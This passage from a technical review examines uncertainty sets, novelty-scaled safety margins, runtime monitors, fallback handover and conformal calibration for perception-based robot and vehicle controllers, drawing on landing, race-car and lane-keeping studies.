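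All 30 simulated landings under the certified conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions failed. In a second study, a drone flew through a series of gates in varying fog and light. All 20 flights under the certified conditions were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them failed.

The proof holds only while the readings stay within a bound, and some readings exceed it. The aircraft also has to determine in flight whether the current lighting is within the certified region. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes states and conditions in service have the same distribution as the ones they sampled.

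### Margins that grow with novelty

In November 2025, Yun and Azizan published a method, ATOM-CBF, that requires no list of conditions. It uses the raw measurement y, such as the camera image or laser scan from which the perception module computes its reading. A novelty score U(y) should be low when y resembles the training data and high when it does not. The method converts this score into an error margin:

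φⱼ = largest value of |x̂ⱼ − xⱼ| / U(y) in the calibration data,
ε(y) = U(y) · √(φ₁² + … + φₙ²).

Here φⱼ is the largest error in component j per unit of the score, measured on data similar to the training data. The margin ε(y) replaces the fixed radius in the measurement-robust barrier condition, so the controller becomes more conservative as the score rises.

Yun and Azizan tested two scores. For the first, they trained an ensemble of five networks from different random starting weights and summed the variance of the outputs over the components of the state. The second, SCOD, needs only one trained network. It is high when changes to the weights that barely affect the network's output on the training data would strongly affect its output for the new measurement.

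The first test used a simulated small race car that had to drive around an obstacle. A neural network estimated the obstacle's distance and direction from 1,080 laser measurements. The network was trained only on round obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m, but the tests used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

| Safety filter | Collided | Reached the goal | Got stuck | True distance within the margin |
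|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier condition | 18.0% | 63.6% | 18.4% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 0% | 96.1% | 3.9% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with the ensemble | 0% | 33.7% | 66.3% | 70.3% |

The two scores differ in how much they rise for new obstacles. SCOD's average score rose by a factor of about 2.5, which increased the distance margin from 0.16 m to about 0.4 m. The ensemble's score often rose tenfold or more, which increased the margin from 0.18 m to 1.8 m or more, and the car often found no way past the obstacle.

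In a second simulation, a four-legged robot had to avoid an obstacle using camera images. The network had learned from high-contrast scenes with a sphere, but the tests used a cube in a washed-out scene imitating dense fog. With the standard filter, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs, compared with 2 percent in familiar scenes. It had no collisions with ATOM-CBF, using either score.

### Why the assurance is only empirical

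The barrier theorem requires every error to stay within its margin. With SCOD, the distance error was within its margin at only about a fifth of the time steps, so the theorem cannot explain why the car never collided. Perhaps many of the errors were in a harmless direction, or the Lipschitz constants in the filter left enough extra room.

Conformal prediction could turn a similar ratio of error to score into a coverage guarantee, but only if new measurements come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Yun and Azizan designed their method for measurements from a different distribution. They also point out that the score may be unrelated to the size of the error. Five networks with the same training data can all give the same wrong answer, and the margin then stays small.

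The ratio φ is not a true worst case either, because Yun and Azizan discard calibration points whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15 percent of the data in the race-car test. When all the points are kept, the ratio for distance more than doubles, and the share of SCOD runs that reach the goal falls from 96.1 to 28.3 percent. The tests also used a relaxed filter that does not guarantee safety, like the one Dean and colleagues describe.

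The evidence for safety therefore comes from the tests. If a robot completes 100 independent runs without a collision, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that its collision rate is below 3 percent, but only for that robot in that kind of scene.

Both scores also require more than access to a network's inputs and outputs. SCOD uses the network's weights, and an ensemble requires training several networks. Engineers who buy a finished perception module may therefore be unable to compute either score.

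### What to monitor in service

Some monitors need only the image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds on software that finds runways in images taken during landing:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended range.
- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images.
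- A model monitor rejects an image if the values in the network's last layer differ from those seen during correct detections.

Without monitors, the software made an error on 20.2 percent of the test images. With all three, undetected errors fell to 10.5 percent, but the monitors also rejected 31.1 percent of all test images even though the software had processed them correctly. The researchers conclude that this is too many for safety-critical use.

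They then added fog, blur and other defects to the images. The operating-conditions monitor could not detect these defects because they did not change the position data. The table shows some of the image monitor's results as shares of all images.

| Images | Errors without a monitor | Errors the image monitor missed | Correct results it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
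| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

The monitor caught nearly all errors in heavy fog, largely by rejecting almost every image. It missed most errors in light fog and five out of six errors with the blur, although the blur caused more errors than heavy fog did. An image's novelty is not the same as the size of the perception error, so engineers have to test a monitor against actual errors.

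Slow changes, such as a lens that gets dirtier over several weeks, may never trigger an alarm on a single image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats tracking the data's overall distribution over time as a separate task. A simple version would compare the share of rejected images from week to week.

### When to hand over to a fallback

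For a controller based on GP sets, any of the following is a reason to hand over:

- A measured condition, such as fog density, is outside the range that engineers sampled.
- The novelty score or an image property is more extreme than in almost all the calibration data.
- The set from a new reading does not overlap with the prediction from the previous set.
- No command satisfies the robust barrier condition.

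In the fog example, the last of these gives no warning until the car is far over the line, because the set stays small. The overlap test works only if the fog appears suddenly, so that the set for a car at 3.2 m jumps from 3.0–3.4 m to 2.4–2.8 m between two readings. If the fog thickens over two seconds and the prediction allows sideways speeds of up to 0.5 m/s, each new set still overlaps the prediction. The car therefore also needs a monitor that uses the image or a measurement of the fog.

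The handover must also happen early enough. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system was active in conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected the outcome in three of the nine crashes.

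NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla how long each stage of a handover takes: recognizing an obscured area after it comes into view, deciding whether to disengage, alerting the driver and disengaging. In the fog example, a car at 3.2 m moving at the full permitted velocity reaches the line in about five seconds, so all these stages and the driver's reaction must fit within that time.

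False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. At ten readings per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per reading produces about six false alarms a minute. Requiring five alarms in a row would remove many of them but delay warnings by about half a second. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, recommends setting the alarm threshold on separate clean data and measuring false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

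A fallback also needs information that the same fault has not corrupted. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. If the car steers to the roadside using the same lane detector, it will be 0.6 m off there too. The fallback could instead use a driver, radar or satellite positioning, none of which depends on the lane detector. The decision to return to normal operation should depend on the image or the measured conditions, because the detector's readings can look normal while the fog persists.

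## Choosing between a Gaussian process and other set estimators

A Gaussian process is one way to turn pairs of readings and true states into a high-confidence set. In 2023, Sun and colleagues introduced the term "inverse perception contract" for any map from a perceived value to a set that should contain the true value with high probability. Neural networks and lists of held-out errors can also supply such a map, but the guarantees and the number of samples required differ.

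### A network that outputs an ellipsoid

In the landing-pad experiment described earlier, a neural network outputs the ellipsoid directly by computing a centre c and a 3 × 3 matrix C from the reading and the quadcopter's state. The ellipsoid contains every position y with ‖C(y − c)‖ ≤ 1, so it can tilt, whereas the GP ellipsoids of 2022 always line up with the coordinate axes.

Write g for the value of ‖C(y − c)‖ at the pad's true position. Training minimises the average of

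max(0, 1 + (g − 1)/α) − λ ln det(CᵀC).

The α term penalises misses. It is above 1 when the true position lies outside the ellipsoid and reaches zero only when g is at most 1 − α. The λ term penalises volume, because otherwise the network could return an ellipsoid as large as the room.

Engineers cannot directly set this network's confidence level to 95 percent, because the miss rate depends indirectly on α and λ. For a single component with Gaussian errors and α = 0.1, the best half-width is two standard deviations if λ is 0.39 and three if λ is 0.035. Engineers have to train the network, count the misses on fresh data and adjust λ. The training loss also has no effect on the ellipsoid at readings unlike any in the data. A GP's variance grows at such readings, but a network may return a small ellipsoid in the wrong place.

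### Why the error bound is empty at 5,000 samples

The method comes with a theorem about average coverage. If the N training samples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2Nε²),

miss rate ≤ average miss penalty on the training data + (12 L_g/α) √(P/N) + ε.

Here each penalty is capped at 1, P is the number of network parameters, and L_g is the largest change in g per unit change in those parameters.

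The network has 15 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons, and 12 outputs, for a total of 10,892 parameters. With 5,000 samples, the middle term is 17.7 L_g/α. A miss rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if this term is well below 1.

For this network, the term is far above 1. One of the parameters shifts the ellipsoid's centre up or down, and the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is at most 5 cm high. Its shortest semi-axis is then at most 2.5 cm, so if the network uses metres, L_g is at least 40. With α = 1, the middle term is at least 700, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about a trillion samples. A larger α does not help, because the miss penalty is then at least 1 − 1/α even when the pad is at the centre.

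Fresh data give a much better guarantee, because the number of parameters doesn't matter once the network is fixed. In their aircraft-landing study, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the true miss rate by the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability 1 − δ. For n = 300 and 95 percent confidence, the added term is 7 percentage points. They apply the inequality to the same samples they use for fitting, where it does not strictly hold.

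### The landing test

The quadcopter uses the size of the ellipsoid to decide whether a measurement is precise enough for landing. If the ellipsoid fits into a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm, the quadcopter flies to the point directly above the ellipsoid's centre, level with its top, and switches off its motors. Otherwise it flies towards the centre until it reaches the ellipsoid's surface, and measures again. If the final ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, the motors stop inside the target box.

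Sun and colleagues placed the pad at ten random locations, and all ten landings with the learned set were safe. When they replaced the learned set with a ball of radius 0.1 mm around the reading, only one landing in ten was safe.

The tiny ball always passes the size test, so the baseline accepts its first measurement and does not correct it. With the learned set, the quadcopter rejected the first measurement and took a more accurate one, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of measuring again from the benefit of correcting the reading. Ten safe landings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Nothing guarantees that each new measurement is better than the last, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring forever.

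### Several ellipsoids for one reading

A single ellipsoid is larger than it needs to be when a reading fits several separate states, because it also covers the states between them. In *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) train a network that outputs up to seven Gaussians and use the union of their 95 percent ellipses as the set. For the lane reading that fits both +1 m and −1 m, this set could be two short intervals, and the controller would not have to be safe at the positions between them.

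Their own application is obstacle avoidance. A simulated robot detects furniture with a depth camera, and the union of ellipses should cover the points that belong to the furniture. The training loss rewards covering these points and penalises covering free space. Another term fits the mixture's density to the points, which keeps the ellipses from all converging to the same place.

| Scene | Set | Steps with at least 95% of points covered | Covered points per unit of area | Successful runs out of 50 |
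|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sofas | One ellipse | 97.9% | 4.05 | 37 |
| | Two ellipses | 99.4% | 4.60 | 43 |
| | Gaussian mixture | 99.0% | 5.58 | 45 |
| Sofa and chair | One ellipse | 90.9% | 4.87 | 38 |
| | Two ellipses | 97.3% | 6.25 | 35 |
| | Gaussian mixture | 98.3% | 7.35 | 44 |

A successful run reaches the goal within 500 steps without a collision. The mixture helped most with the sofa and chair. With two sofas, its lead over two ellipses was small enough to be due to chance. For a single chair, one ellipse was more compact than the mixture.

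If the true values follow a mixture of the fitted Gaussians, the union of the ellipses contains them with at least 95 percent probability. Each value has a 95 percent chance of falling in the ellipse of the Gaussian it comes from, and the other ellipses can only increase the coverage. But the network may not find every explanation. If −1 m accounts for 1 percent of the cases behind a reading, a network that finds only +1 m can still cover nearly 99 percent of them.

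The theorem of Du and colleagues instead bounds the expected training loss over independent runs, up to an unspecified constant. They then use this loss as an upper bound on the miss rate. This step is wrong because the loss replaces "inside or outside" with a smooth score that equals one half on an ellipse's edge. Each Gaussian can have a weight as large as 1, and a point just outside five ellipses of weight 1 has a combined score of 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. Its loss is only 0.03, although it is a miss. With five such ellipses, the miss rate can be up to 31 times the loss. Engineers therefore have to measure the coverage of the ellipses' union on fresh data. They should also reverse the sign of the printed barrier function, which is positive inside the obstacles.

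Another way to handle ambiguity is to learn the forward map from true states to readings. The contracts of Li and colleagues give a ball of possible readings for each state. Ordinary regression estimates the ball's centre, and quantile regression estimates its radius, penalising overestimates and underestimates unequally so that a chosen share of the training readings falls inside the ball. A controller could then collect every state whose ball contains the current reading. This set includes −1 m even if the car is rarely there, provided that engineers sampled the area around −1 m well enough to learn its ball.

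However, the controller has to search through all states at every step. Miao and colleagues' Bayesian neural network avoids this search. They trained it on 80 percent of about 5,000 pairs from three hours of simulated driving, so its sets again depend on how often each state occurs in the data. The network also has no adjustable confidence level.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets error margins from held-out data and works with any of these estimators. The split version fits the model on one part of the data and uses another to set the margins. For a GP with one uncertain component, the procedure is as follows.

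1. Fit the GP and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run the perception module at k new random states. At each one, compute the score |x − x̂ − μ|/σ, the distance between the true state and the corrected reading in standard deviations.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (k + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.
4. Use this score as the multiplier in place of 1.96.

Suppose k is 39 and the five largest scores are 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.4. The position is 40 × 0.95 = 38, so the multiplier is the second-largest score, 2.6. A reading with σ = 0.10 m gets an interval of ±0.26 m, and one with σ = 0.20 m gets ±0.52 m.

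The procedure works because a new state's score is equally likely to have any of the 40 ranks among itself and the 39 held-out scores. The interval misses the true state only if the new score is one of the two largest, which happens with probability 2/40, or 5 percent. This argument requires the new state to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but it does not assume Gaussian errors, a correct kernel or a correct noise model. Yang and colleagues point out that the margin is infinite with too few held-out samples. Coverage of 95 percent requires at least 19.

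The 95 percent coverage is an average over new states and over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, so a particular calibration set can give lower coverage. With 39 held-out states, one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below about 88 percent. With 1,000, that threshold rises to just under 94 percent. The guarantee applies only to a single reading, so a whole run needs the run-level calibration described earlier.

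### Rescaling the GP's ellipsoid

When several components are uncertain, the GP can determine the shape of the set and the held-out data can determine its size. The score is D, as in the run-level calibration, but with one value per reading. If the held-out scores give a multiplier of 3.1 instead of the theoretical 2.45 for two components, the ellipse in the earlier car example grows from semi-axes of 0.49 m and 0.073 radians to 0.62 m and 0.093 radians. The same method can give the neural ellipsoid a confidence level, with g as the score. Holding out 1,000 of the 5,000 samples would give the average guarantee that the theorem could not provide.

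*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (Fisher, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) tests this rescaling on a GP that predicts the energy and atomic forces of silicon crystals. Each prediction is a vector of 49 to 385 numbers. With 120 crystals for calibration and 80 for testing, the share of vectors inside the ellipsoids closely followed the stated level. The score uses the GP's full covariance, so the ellipsoids can tilt when errors are correlated.

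The guarantee also holds for any linear combination of the components, such as the lateral position alone, but the resulting interval is wider than necessary. For one Gaussian component, an interval of ±2.45σ contains 98.6 percent of the errors. Fisher and colleagues also describe a score that uses only the combination of interest. This score returns coverage to the stated level but requires a separate calibration for each combination. When they predicted the energy needed to remove an atom, separate intervals for each component, which split the failure probability between them, were up to 2.3 times as wide as this method's intervals. If safety depends mainly on the distance to the lane line, engineers can calibrate that distance directly.

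Their work also shows how easily calibration data can differ from the cases being predicted. To predict a crystal's stiffness, they needed the energies of 24 slightly deformed copies of one crystal, but they calibrated on 24 crystals picked at random. Later steps of the calculation also added approximation errors that were absent from the calibration data. Coverage was adequate in the main experiments but fell below the stated level in some variants. In perception, the hard samples from the adaptive loop would cause a similar mismatch, so engineers should not calibrate on them.

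Rescaling also multiplies every set by the same factor. Suppose one reading in 200 comes from a confused position ten standard deviations from the fitted mean. Calibration at 95 percent leaves these readings outside their sets, while calibration at 99.9 percent gives every reading a multiplier of about ten, including the unambiguous ones.

A poor shape therefore leads to large sets rather than low average coverage. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that conformal ellipsoids are smallest when the errors have an elliptical distribution and the model estimates it accurately. Otherwise they may be much larger than necessary. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the main alternative, which ranks states by their estimated probability density. The resulting sets can have any shape, including several separate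 pieces when a reading is ambiguous.

### Calibration when samples are scarce

Holding out data is a drawback when each sample requires a computationally intensive simulation. Splitting 40 samples in half leaves 20 for fitting the GP and 20 for calibration, with the largest calibration score used as the multiplier. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) instead use every sample for both fitting and calibration. They consider exact observations of a fixed function, as in the Dubins and cart-pole benchmarks.

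Without noise, the GP passes through every training point, so coverage at those points is uninformative. Pion and Vazquez therefore use the leave-one-out residuals introduced earlier. Their conformal method ranks a candidate value among these residuals and guarantees average coverage without a held-out set, but it requires independent random samples, and its predictive distribution rises in steps. A second method keeps the GP's mean and replaces the Gaussian with a smooth bell curve whose tails adapt to the residuals. This is more convenient for choosing new samples but lacks the exact guarantee.

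Such a correction is often necessary. On a standard test function with 150 samples, the usual way of fitting the kernel produced accurate predictions but badly calibrated intervals. Both methods improved the calibration without making the predictions less accurate. More worryingly, earlier theory shows that when engineers fit the length scale of a squared-exponential kernel to the data, the coverage of the GP's credible sets goes to zero for a large class of functions as data accumulate.

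### The cost of an exact GP

Fitting an exact GP to N training samples requires factorising an N × N matrix, which takes time proportional to N³. Going from 500 to 5,000 samples makes each fit about 1,000 times slower, and finding good kernel parameters takes many fits. At run time, computing the mean takes time proportional to N, and computing the variance takes time proportional to N². The neural ellipsoid's run time does not depend on the number of training samples, and was about 3 ms per reading on the quadcopter's small onboard computer.

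The simplest remedy is to fit an exact GP to fewer samples. If engineers choose the subset without looking at the errors, the uniform error bounds still apply but become wider.

Inducing-point methods keep all the data but summarise them through M artificial points, which reduces the fitting time to about N·M². The approximation can make the error bars unreliable. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), such a model trained 30 to 40 times faster than the exact GP. Its 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of the test points with 10 inducing points, but only 5, 15 and 10 percent with 20, 30 and 40. More inducing points should improve the approximation, so the fits probably failed. Conformal rescaling could restore average coverage, but the sets would be very large.

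Finite-feature methods replace the kernel with M fixed functions, so the GP becomes an ordinary linear regression with a Gaussian prior on M coefficients. Evaluating a choice of kernel parameters then takes time proportional to M³, after a single pass through the data. According to Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, no earlier scalable GP came with a uniform error bound. Their version uses sines and cosines on a regular grid of frequencies and keeps those with the largest weights in the kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every input is at most

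|r − Pr| + β·σ_r,

where Pr is the part of r that the chosen features can represent. The factor β is the one in the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis plus a small term for the missing features. The leftover |r − Pr| is at most 2B times the square root of the sum of the discarded weights.

The number of features grows quickly with the number of inputs. The earlier lane example has readings from −3.5 to 3.5 m, a length scale of 1 m, σ_f = 0.2 m and B = 2. Keeping the leftover below 1 mm there takes 13 features with one input, about 150 with two inputs of the same range, and about 17,000 with four. With four inputs, an exact GP on 5,000 samples would need less computation.

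Jagdt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, where the GP learned the error of a dynamics model with three inputs. The controller explored about as well as it did with an exact GP, and its computing time hardly grew with the amount of data. For perception, engineers would still need a valid B and a limit on the scatter.

### Which method suits which case

None of the studies of neural and mixture-based contracts compares its method with a GP on the same readings, so the table is based on the methods' properties rather than a direct test.

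| Case | Suitable method | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few expensive samples, few inputs | Exact GP with leave-one-out calibration | Average coverage with randomly drawn samples; coverage at every state only with valid limits on the norm and the scatter | Wrong kernel, or sets that shrink around one explanation of an ambiguous reading |
| Many samples, one or two inputs | Finite-feature GP | Uniform bound on r, given a valid norm limit | Norm limit too small |
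| Many samples, many inputs | Neural ellipsoid with conformal rescaling | Average coverage | Small, misplaced sets at unfamiliar readings |
| Ambiguous readings, many samples | Gaussian mixture, tested on fresh data | Only what the test supports | Rare explanation missing from the union |
| Ambiguous readings, few states to search | Forward contract, inverted at run time | Average coverage, if tested on fresh data | Confused states missing from the samples |
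| Any fitted estimator, plenty of representative new data | Split conformal prediction | Average coverage, whatever the error distribution | Misses concentrated at particular states |
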